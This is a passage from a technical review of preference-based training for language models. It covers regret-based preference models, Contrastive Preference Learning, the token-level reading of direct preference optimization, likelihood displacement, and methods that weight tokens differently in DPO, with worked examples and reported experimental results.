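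Letting segments run past the end of an episode, by adding steps with zero reward, partly corrects the bias. In 30 randomly generated grids, this moved the maximum value of g in each state closer to zero and greatly improved the results of using g as a reward, but the researchers could not predict the direction of the bias. Text contains no loops, since each token creates a new prefix. But token rewards that are slightly too high would still encourage a policy to delay the end marker, and rewards that are too low would encourage it to stop early.

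The same paper reinterprets chatbot training, treating a whole reply as one action in a conversation. Standard training picks replies for their immediate score and ignores later turns, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the reply's expected effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring reply makes sense. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, and neither assigns credit to individual tokens within a reply.

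### Contrastive Preference Learning

If preferences reveal advantages, a learner may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, trained policies directly on judgements that follow the regret model. Their derivation uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds −α log π(u | s) to the reward for each step. The constant α sets how much the objective pays a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The KL penalty in language-model training is a variant of the same idea, with the reference policy as the starting point. Under this objective, the best policy satisfies

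A*(s, u) = α log π*(u | s)

Substituting this into the regret model gives a loss that contains only the policy's own probabilities. Leaving out the discount factor, it is

−log σ(α Σ log π(u | s) over the preferred segment − α Σ log π(u | s) over the rejected segment)

Minimising this loss is ordinary supervised learning on pairs and needs no reward model, value network or PPO. The probabilities at each state must sum to 1, which also fixes the overall level of the advantages. Any policy with such probabilities is optimal for some reward function, so the learned advantages are always consistent with each other. Direct preference optimization, a widely used way of training language models without a reward model, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state.

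The change of objective slightly alters what the model predicts for individual tokens. In the two-token language with α = 1, the best policy chooses *a* as the first token with probability 0.607. Contrastive Preference Learning therefore predicts that a judge comparing only first tokens will pick *a* 60.7% of the time, against 73.1% for the original regret model. The predictions differ because the original model assumes a policy that always follows *a* with *a*, whereas the maximum-entropy policy sometimes follows it with *b*, which makes opening with *a* less valuable. A token's advantage thus depends on which policy is assumed to finish the text. Judgements of whole responses cannot test that assumption, because the two versions make the same predictions for complete responses.

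With limited data, many policies fit the judgements equally well, and some give high probability to actions nobody has compared. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that stay close to actions in the dataset.

The experiments with Contrastive Preference Learning used six simulated robot-arm tasks and segments of 64 steps. An expert policy judged the segments by regret, which matched the method's assumptions. The main baseline first learned a reward function and then ran reinforcement learning on the stored data. With one comparison for every two segments, Contrastive Preference Learning outperformed the baseline on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's exact state, and performed about the same when the policy received camera images. On images, it trained about 1.6 times as fast and used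 2.1 million parameters, compared with the baseline's 9.6 million.

Results with human judgements were mixed. Trained on only 100 or 500 judgements per dataset, the method scored 109 to the rival's 89 on one hopping task, but 48 to the rival's 72 on one of the walking tasks. The researchers suspect that the walking judgements did not follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. None of these experiments involved language. Later work such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) has built on the regret-based loss.

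### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that learning from regret requires the judge to have correct beliefs about the world. In their example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure. One path moves one step left, towards the edge, and the other takes two steps towards the treasure. A judge who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, prefers the first path. A learner who knows the grid has walls, and assumes the judge knows this too, will conclude that moving left is rewarding in itself.

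Marklund and Van Roy's alternative scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, Σ r + V(end), where V is the judge's estimate of the return that will follow, which may be wrong. The learner fits r and V together so that r represents the judge's goals and V the judge's beliefs. They prove that this recovers the right goals if the judge's preferences meet two consistency conditions.

They also simulated two judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. From about 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths, the method recovered the shared reward function from either judge, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also works if judges use partial return, which is equivalent to V being zero everywhere. But if they judge by regret and hold false beliefs, none of the three models recovers their goals. *Misalignment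 from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice, but there is still little evidence on how well that model describes real people.

For complete responses, V(end) is zero, so the bootstrapped return is again the total reward. For unfinished responses to a single prompt, the ambiguity of token rewards makes it hard to separate goals from beliefs. Each prefix can arise in only one way, so comparing prefixes yields a single number for each. Any split of that number between reward already earned and value still to come fits the judgements equally well.

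### Teaching people to use a preference model

Developers can ask people to judge in the way that a formula assumes, instead of searching for the formula that best describes people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The first experiment had about 40 subjects in each group, and the others had nine or ten.

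| What the researchers changed | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's score | Significant | Significant |
| Taught subjects to calculate the score | Significant | Significant |
| Taught the score in one game and tested subjects in another | Significant | None |
| Reworded the question | Small but significant | Small, not significant |

Showing people the scores is impractical outside an experiment because it requires knowing the reward function that the judgements are supposed to reveal. Teaching people to calculate regret was tiring, which the researchers think is why the training did not carry over to a new game. Untrained people also followed regret fairly closely in that game already, which left less room for improvement.

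Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better reward function. Training subjects to judge by partial return made their judgements fit that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those judgements led to worse driving than those learned from untrained subjects. The researchers attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the reward function.

In the rewording experiment, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" for partial return or "better decision-making" for regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, they asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They hoped people would consider where the van ended up, even if by luck, but the question moved answers significantly towards regret.

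Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training uses comparisons of single replies, where the differences between preference models largely disappear. Those differences would matter to anyone collecting judgements of unfinished text, because asking people which draft is better so far tends to prompt them to judge what is already written, while asking which they would rather continue leads them to guess how each will end.

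## Direct preference optimization read as a per-token value model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) appeared above as a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning, but it came first and has a simpler derivation. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues kept the classical pipeline's objective, reward minus a KL penalty, but dropped the reward model and PPO. They treated a whole response as a single action. In *From r to Q* (April 2024), Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss with each token as an action. They concluded that a model trained on preferences between whole responses also contains an estimate of how good each token is.

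### Deriving the loss for whole responses

The objective is the average of R(x, y) minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Whatever the reward, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy, π*, raises or lowers each response's probability under the reference policy according to its reward. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL term depends on π, and KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so no other policy does better.

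Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

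−log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log-ratio, which is the implicit reward. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As with a reward model, it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model ranks incorrectly. The 2023 paper reports that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

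DPO outperformed PPO in its first experiments. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. PPO's results also got much worse when sampling was more random, while DPO's held up better. These results favour DPO as a simpler training procedure, but they don't depend on what happens at individual tokens.

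### Deriving it again, token by token

The token-level version starts from the KL penalty for one token, −β log π(u | s) + β log π_ref(u | s). Rafailov and colleagues treat the second term, β log π_ref(u | s), as an additional reward. The first term is the entropy bonus from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with β in place of α. In this section, Q* and V* include both terms, so they differ from the values used to define regret.

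With an entropy bonus, the best policy is a softmax of the action values, meaning that it exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π*(u | s) = exp([Q*(s, u) − V*(s)] / β), where V*(s) = β log Σ exp(Q*(s, u) / β)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. V* behaves like a softened maximum and approaches the largest Q* as β shrinks.

The next ingredient is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a token to the value of the prefix it leads to. Writing s′ for that new prefix,

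Q*(s, u) = r(s, u) + β log π_ref(u | s) + V*(s′)

and V* is zero once the response has ended. Substituting this into the logarithm of the policy gives

β log [π*(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] = r(s, u) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The left-hand side is the implicit reward of a single token. The right-hand side is the token's true reward, shaped with the potential V*. When we add up this equation over a response, the intermediate values cancel:

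Σ β log [π*(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] = R(x, y) − V*(x)

V*(x) equals the earlier term β log Z(x), and it likewise cancels from the Bradley-Terry model because the two responses share the prompt x.

The result is the DPO loss, with each log-ratio written as a sum over tokens. Since the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, both derivations produce the same gradients and the same model from the same data. The token-level reading is therefore an interpretation of DPO and adds no training signal. In *T-REG*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that DPO gives the gradient of every token in a response the same weight, which depends only on how wrong the model is about the pair as a whole.

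The model can learn how credit differs between tokens only from the comparisons. If two responses begin with the same words, the log-ratios of those words are identical and cancel, so the pair trains the model only from the first differing token onward. Most pairs diverge within a few tokens, and dividing credit more finely among the remaining tokens depends on the network generalising across many pairs, much as the reward network of Christiano and colleagues did across overlapping clips.

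### Reading the logits as Q

A language model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, then applies a softmax to the logits to get probabilities. The best policy is also a softmax, of Q*/β, so we can read a model's logits, multiplied by β, as action values.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that token-level reward functions and Q* functions correspond one-to-one in text generation. The proof can work backwards from the end of a response because generation never returns to an earlier state. No tokens follow the last one, so its Q* determines its reward. Once all later rewards are known, the same argument determines the reward of the token before them.

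Every language model, even one with random weights, is therefore optimal for some token-level reward, so the result is weaker than it sounds. This reward may be bizarre, and the 2024 paper says that it need not be "smooth or well-behaved". Preference training has to make it match what people prefer.

Calling the logits Q is also imprecise. Adding 5 to every logit at one prefix raises every Q at that prefix but does not change the probabilities. The DPO loss contains only probabilities, so training on preferences cannot determine the constant. It does determine the difference between Q* and V*, which is an advantage. The paper's subtitle would be more accurate if it called the language model an advantage function, and the text states that DPO always fits an optimal advantage function for some reward.

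The paper's Theorem 1 concerns how much this form can express. Take any token-level rewards, together with all the others that imply the same preferences between complete responses. Given a reference policy and a positive β, that family always includes a member of the form

r(s, u) = β log π(u | s) − β log π_ref(u | s)

for some policy π. DPO therefore loses nothing by writing rewards this way. The result requires both responses in a pair to start from the same prompt and run to the end, with no value left afterwards. The proof also relies on each token leading to exactly one new prefix, and the logarithm makes sense only if the reference policy gives every token some probability.

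The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that training on a finite set of pairs will find it. Rafailov and colleagues write that the data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will recover the rewards a judge had in mind for particular tokens, which verdicts on whole responses do not determine.

### The two-token language, finished

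All these quantities are easy to calculate in the two-token language with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. The table assumes that the reward arrives with the last token.

| Token | Reward r | Q* | Probability under π* | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0 | 0.741 | 0.607 | +0.194 |
| b first | 0 | 0.307 | 0.393 | −0.240 |
| a after a | 2 | 1.307 | 0.881 | +0.566 |
| b after a | 0 | −0.693 | 0.119 | −1.434 |
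| a or b after b | 1 | 0.307 | 0.5 | 0 |

The implicit rewards add up to 0.760 for aa, −1.240 for ab, and −0.240 for both ba and bb. So aa leads ab by 2 and the other two by 1, as in the true rewards. Each total is 1.240 below the true reward, and this gap is V* at the prompt. It is also the net score of the best policy, compared with 1 for the reference policy and 0.614 for always producing aa.

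Both tokens of aa now get credit, although the reward came only with the second. The first a gets +0.194 because it makes the best response reachable. If the reward came with the first token instead, as in table B of the previous section, both Q* values after a would drop by 2, but the last two columns would stay the same.

The numbers in the last column do change with β. At β = 0.1, the reward for opening with b is −0.861 instead of −0.240, and the reward for the second token of aa is 0.069 instead of 0.566. The totals still differ by 2 and 1, so both settings fit the verdicts equally well. With a smaller β, the policy almost always chooses the better continuation, so opening with b is a bigger mistake and the final a improves less on the expected outcome. An implicit token reward therefore depends on both the judges' preferences between responses and the developer's choice of β.

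### Does DPO find the tokens that matter?

If training works as the theory allows, a DPO model should give low implicit rewards to the tokens that spoil a response. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, after training it with DPO on Reddit summaries. Their main example is a post by someone who told an interviewer they expected $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. In a correct summary of the post, they changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the two false statements stood out and the other tokens hardly changed. The second error also stood out separately, even though the first had already made the text wrong.

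An appendix shows two more summaries, in which the model flags "busted knee" and "iPhone" as errors. These errors are easy to detect because they directly contradict the post, which the model is given. The paper does not report how often the method finds errors or raises false alarms, and it describes the observations as qualitative and in need of a larger study.

*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, less favorable example from answers to a school mathematics problem. DPO's largest implicit rewards went to line breaks in both the preferred and the rejected answer, while the amounts the answers depended on, such as "$7" and "$133", received little. The paper suggests two causes. The implicit reward depends on how likely the policy is to generate a token, and a badly trained policy can assign high probability to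 a wrong number. It also depends on the reference policy, whose oddities can produce outliers.

Training may leave such rewards in place for a simpler reason. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers' total rewards. If both answers contain about the same number of line breaks, a bonus for line breaks raises both totals by about the same amount and barely changes the loss. Enough comparisons between answers that differ only in their line breaks would remove the bonus, but ordinary datasets contain few such comparisons.

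Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a different fault, using a prompt that asked for the first number when 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 are arranged in descending order. DPO gave lower rewards to some wrong tokens, including "13", but its rewards were otherwise nearly uniform and missed subtler differences between the answers. Jiang (2025) presents the comparison again in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*. On held-out pairs, DPO's summed rewards ranked the preferred response higher 72.19% of the time, against 73.60% for the researchers' own variant, DPO-BMC. DPO can evidently rank whole responses about as well as a method with sharper token rewards, so ranking accuracy is poor evidence that a method assigns credit to the right tokens.

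Zhou and colleagues report three more failures in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO gave a positive reward to a word in full capitals when the prompt asked for only an initial capital. It also rewarded a wrong answer to a question about dogs and gave no positive reward to a correct answer of 4.

These critics were all promoting their own methods, and neither their few hand-picked failures nor the three hand-picked successes can establish an error rate. Zhou and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no benchmark for token-level rewards, but their paper contains one indirect measurement. When they fed DPO's token rewards back into training as an additional signal, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 47.0% to 49.8%. On the harder Arena-Hard, it rose from 35.9% to 36.9%. Token rewards obtained simply by prompting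 the model did better, at 50.8% and 40.3%. DPO's token rewards therefore seem to contain some useful information, though less than the prompted rewards.

Changing the prompt can also produce a pattern like the one in the salary example. *From r to Q* took concentrated changes in log-probability as a sign of credit assignment, and *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested for them in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment compared the model's log-probabilities under a prompt stating that a user prefers mornings with those under a prompt that left the preference blank, and the changes were concentrated on the relevant tokens. This is encouraging for using log-ratios as token scores. It also suggests some caution about treating the salary example as evidence that DPO had *learned* to locate errors from whole-response verdicts, since here the log-ratios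 were localised when only the prompt differed. But Meta's tuning of Llama 3.1 had included DPO, so the test does not show what a model without preference training would do.

Token rankings change even within a single training run. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward and found that the ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. A developer who stopped training earlier would therefore have credited or blamed a somewhat different set of tokens. New methods still start from this decomposition, including *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which adds a risk score for each token.

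### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar wording

The sum of the token rewards can be tested properly because the labels are for whole responses. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how often implicit and ordinary reward models rank new pairs correctly. Both kinds were trained from the same six language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss. The ordinary reward models did better on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit ones did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects without such rewording.

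An ordinary reward model scores a summary of the text inside the network, so a training step tends to move the scores of responses with similar meanings in the same direction. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising it for one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. This ties DPO's rewards to wording more closely than a judge's opinion is likely to be. That fits with the trouble over line breaks, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

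An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so the difficulty of writing them does not explain why implicit models do worse. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. Such a route is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told right from wrong routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary model, yet failed to generate a single correct route. This is possible because a high implicit reward means only that a response has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, and it can still be extremely unlikely.

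### Beam search

Under the token-level theory, searching for high reward is also the same as searching for high probability under the best policy, and needs no separate value network. Suppose a program looks several tokens ahead and picks the continuation with the highest total reward, including the reference terms and the value V* of the prefix it reaches. Substituting the equation for the implicit token reward makes the intermediate values cancel again, leaving the sum of β log π*(u | s) along the path plus V* at the start, which is the same for every path and so does not affect the choice.

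Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. They trained models with three values of β and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the preferred ones in the dataset, on 256 held-out prompts. Going from one beam to five raised win rates by 10 to 15%. Adding more beams made the results worse and the summaries extremely long. With 20 beams, a summary about a woman who pricked her hand on a syringe at work went on to copy out the original post.

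The researchers interpret the decline as over-optimisation, in which a wider search finds texts that the learned reward scores too highly. This interpretation fits the theory, but so do less interesting ones. A model trained with PPO similarly improved at two beams and declined beyond that. The theory allows for this because PPO aims at the same optimal policy, but it means the pattern is not specific to DPO. The paper reports beam search only for models that had already had preference training. Running the same search on the reference policy would have shown how much of the gain comes from beam search itself.

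### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of even the preferred responses. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. If the log-probability of the preferred response drops by 2 and that of the rejected one by 5, the gap grows by 3 and the loss decreases.

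Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a fall is to be expected. For any policy π and any prefix,

average of β log [π(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] over tokens u drawn from π_ref = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

At the start of training, the two policies are identical and both sides are zero. Once π has moved, the right-hand side is negative, so the average implicit reward of text from the reference policy must have fallen. The 2023 paper recommends fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses when no suitable model is available. Those responses are then typical of the reference policy, so their implicit rewards should fall too. The measurements agreed with this prediction. With fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries declined while the gap between them widened. Without it, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred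 summaries stayed above zero.

In the toy language, a preferred response's probability can fall without harm. A judge usually prefers ba to ab, yet ba's probability drops from 0.25 to 0.197 under the best policy, because aa is better than both and takes some of ba's probability.

Direct preference optimization can lower the probability of the preferred response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and demonstrated it on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. Something similar happened in base models that had received no fine-tuning, where the 2024 account gives no particular reason to expect it.

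Razin and colleagues trace the problem to similarity between the two answers. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a training step moves the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. The lists for "No" and "Never" are similar, so the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may point more towards "Yes" than towards "No". For longer responses, they developed a similarity score based on the model's internal states, which identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop.

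Later research has kept parts of both explanations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that likelihoods also fell sharply on test data, and likewise attributes the drop to similarity within pairs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a gradient analysis that found a strong dependence on the fine-tuned starting model, as the 2024 explanation would suggest. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) is closer to that 2024 explanation. It argues that learning many-sided preferences flattens the policy, which moves probability away from the reference policy's peaks, where preferred responses tend to lie. It considers this shift part of learning rather than a defect.

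According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO makes a response more likely when it wins more often than the current model predicts. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons will therefore become less likely if the model predicts 80%, so a good response can lose probability even when the data has no faults.

The 2024 equation is correct, and it explains why responses typical of the reference policy must become less likely on average. But it is an incomplete account of likelihood displacement. It does not show how far a particular response's probability will fall or what will replace that response, and displacement also occurs without the fine-tuning that the argument relies on. As of February 2026, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) was still investigating when a loss of this kind avoids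 driving both responses' probabilities towards zero.

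## Giving tokens different weights in direct preference optimization

Several methods published since 2024 change how DPO sums a response's token log-ratios but keep the same whole-response labels. TDPO adds a correction at every prefix, while most of its successors multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. The labels contain no judgments of individual tokens, so the weights must come from another source.

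### Comparing each token with the reference policy's average

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, gave each prefix its own objective. Their method, TDPO, looks for the next-token probabilities that maximise

average of A^ref(s, u) over tokens u drawn from π − β × KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s))

Here A^ref(s, u) is the advantage of token u when the reference policy writes everything after it. The reference policy scores zero on this objective, so the best policy scores at least zero and its average advantage cannot be negative. Zeng and colleagues prove that a policy with this property at every prefix earns at least as much expected reward as the reference policy. The solution has the same form as in DPO:

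π*(u | s) = π_ref(u | s) × exp(Q^ref(s, u) / β) / Z(s)

Taking logarithms gives Q^ref(s, u) = β log [π*(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] + β log Z(s).

The next step rewrites the Bradley-Terry model in terms of advantages. As with regret, the value of the shared prompt cancels, so summed advantages can replace total rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(Σ A^ref over y⁺ − Σ A^ref over y⁻)

The two responses pass through different prefixes, so their Z terms do not cancel against each other. They cancel inside each advantage instead, because subtracting the reference policy's average Q^ref removes log Z(s), which is the same for every token at a prefix. This leaves

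A^ref(s, u) = β log [π*(u | s) / π_ref(u | s)] + β × KL(π_ref(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s))

Write G for DPO's gap between the two implicit rewards, and SeqKL(y) for KL(π_ref ‖ π) added up over the prefixes of y. The preference probability is then σ(G − δ), where

δ = β × SeqKL(y⁻) − β × SeqKL(y⁺)

DPO fits the same verdicts without δ because its token-level derivation assumes that the trained policy will finish the response, whereas TDPO assumes that the reference policy will. In the two-token language with β = 1, the reference policy's average reward is 1 after either first token. TDPO's best policy therefore changes only the second token's probabilities and leaves the first token at 50–50, while DPO's best policy chooses a as the first token with probability 0.607. Reward minus the KL penalty is 1.217 for TDPO's policy and 1.240 for DPO's. Optimizing only one token ahead lowers this value slightly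 in this example, but it means that the two methods train towards different policies.

δ also uses KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the usual KL(π ‖ π_ref), which penalizes the trained policy for producing tokens that the reference policy rarely would. The version in δ discourages the trained policy from abandoning tokens that the reference policy often produces, which should preserve variety.

The first version of the loss, TDPO1, is −log σ(G − δ). Training can reduce it by shrinking the KL divergence on rejected responses, as intended, but also by enlarging the divergence on preferred ones. To prevent this unwanted effect, TDPO2 treats the preferred response's KL divergence as a constant when computing each update. It also multiplies δ by a number α, usually 0.5. TDPO2 departs from the derivation because G − 0.5δ is no longer the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model.

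Zeng and colleagues had noticed that DPO moves away from the reference policy faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. On film reviews, TDPO2 kept the two divergences closer together, and both versions of TDPO earned more reward than DPO at the same KL divergence. Values of α from 1 to 5 made the reward harder to raise. Zeng and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B on a dataset of conversations from Anthropic and measured accuracy against the preferred responses in the test set. They also sampled 25 responses per prompt and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the responses vary more.

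| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| DPO with the KL penalty reversed | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO1 achieves most of the gain in diversity but almost none of the gain in accuracy, which requires TDPO2's modified loss. GPT-4 also judged TDPO2's answers better than those of DPO and PPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions.

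The quality gains have not held up well on newer models. Zhou and colleagues tuned both versions on Llama 3 8B, where TDPO2 reached a length-adjusted win rate of 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.0% for DPO. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 64.3% and 68.9%. They did not measure diversity.

### Weights from a second model

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, object that a preferred response can contain poor tokens, which DPO reinforces along with the good ones. They imagine an ideal dataset in which the next token has the same expected reward at every prefix, so that equal weights would be appropriate. Importance sampling, a way of estimating averages for one distribution from samples of another, lets them imitate this dataset with the real one. They show that each token's frequency in the ideal dataset must be its real frequency divided by

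w(s, u) = k × exp(μ r(s, u))

where k and μ are constants. Putting this correction into TDPO's objective and solving again multiplies the token's log-ratio by w.

The formula requires the token rewards r, which cannot be determined from judgements of whole responses alone. Liu and colleagues estimate them as log [π⁺(u | s) / π⁻(u | s)], limited to the range −0.5 to 1.5, where π⁺ is a model of good behaviour and π⁻ a model of bad behaviour. They set μ to 1 for preferred responses, which gives weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and to −1 for rejected responses, which gives weights from 0.22 to 1.65.

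They tried three ways of making the contrasting pair of models. The first gives a single model opposite prompts, such as "You are a harmless Assistant" and "You are a harmful Assistant". The second fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected responses. The third trains one copy with DPO on the original labels and another on swapped labels. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, then rated the answers of Llama 2 7B after training on each of two datasets.

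| Method | Safe answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, Anthropic's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained pair | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The DPO-trained pair improved safety without reducing helpfulness scores. The prompted version had little effect, and its small differences from DPO are doubtful. On both datasets, its Llama 2 scores match TDPO's in every column except the win rate, possibly because of a copying error. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prompted model judged the data poorly because other models had written it. When the model generated its own training pairs, 68.3% of answers were safe with prompted weights, compared with 49.8% for DPO.

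Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, use a single finished DPO model as the guide. If r̂(s, u) is a token's implicit reward in that model, its weight is

- 1 + α r̂(s, u) in a preferred response
- 1 − α r̂(s, u) in a rejected response

These weights can be very close to 1. For one run with Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues list α = 0.5 and β = 0.01 for the guide. If the guide made a token in the preferred response ten times as likely, the formula gives it a weight of only 1.012. In the run with Llama 3.2 3B, α = 2 and β = 0.1 give the same token a weight of 1.46. In the 8B run, TGDPO won 43.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 34.8% for DPO with the same β in its loss. Such small weights seem unlikely to explain a nine-point difference, so the code may scale them differently from the formula, or some other difference in training may be responsible.

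Positive weights also cannot reverse the direction of an update. If a token in a preferred response has a weight below 1, its own term in the loss still pushes its probability up, only less strongly, so a factual error in a preferred answer still gets some reinforcement. Zhu and colleagues, however, write that such a token will become less likely.

T-REG, the method of Zhou and colleagues, can lower the probability of such a token by adding a second loss to the ordinary DPO loss. It prompts the reference policy once to make the answer better and once to make it worse, then compares the probability of each existing token under the two prompts to get a score between −0.5 and 0.5. In both responses, the second loss raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores. Besides the gains on Llama 3 8B described earlier, T-REG raised Gemma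 2 9B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 68.9% to 70.3%, although the unadjusted rate fell from 66.9% to 66.4%.

### Normalising terms that no longer cancel

When tokens have different weights, the Z terms do not cancel as they do in DPO, because each response's score contains a weighted sum of β log Z(s) over its own prefixes, and the two sums generally differ. TIS-DPO converts this difference into a weighted KL term. Removing that term reduced the share of safe answers only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.3%.

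Zhu and colleagues drop the difference, D. They prove that σ(φ + D) and σ(φ), where φ is the weighted gap between the log-ratios, have the same maxima and that the same changes to the policy increase both, because D does not depend on the policy being trained.

The proof works for one pair with one verdict, but not for a dataset in which judges sometimes disagree. Suppose D is 1 and 73.1% of judges prefer the first response, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that its reward is 1 point higher. The correct φ is then 0, but training without D pushes it to 1. *Se-DPO*, which also weights the tokens, acknowledges that the terms generally do not cancel and describes its loss as an approximation.

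### Weights that change during training

*Se-DPO* (August 2026) recomputes its token weights at every training step, whereas TGDPO and TIS-DPO fix theirs before the main training run. It treats each implicit token reward as a noisy measurement of a true reward. Under this assumption, the noise in the reward gap between two responses is smallest for a given amount of signal when each token's weight is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise.

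Neither quantity is known, so the method replaces the first with the size of the token's current implicit reward and the second with the reference policy's entropy at that prefix, which measures how undecided that policy is about the next token. A network with 16 hidden units combines the two numbers into a weight, and the weights average 1 within each response. Training uses equal weights for roughly the first 4% of steps, and the whole procedure takes about 7% longer than DPO. The network learns from the preference loss, which favours weights that widen the gap between the responses, whether or not they emphasise the right tokens.

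The researchers compared the top fifth of tokens by weight early in training with the top fifth at the end. Only 33.6% overlapped, compared with 20% expected by chance. When tokens were ranked by the raw size of the implicit reward in a separate DPO run, the overlap was 56%. Some of the extra change in the weights may come from the small network, which is still learning. The weights' correlation with their final ranking rose from 0.493 to 1, but it must end at 1 because the final ranking is compared with itself, so that value doesn't show that training settled on the right tokens.

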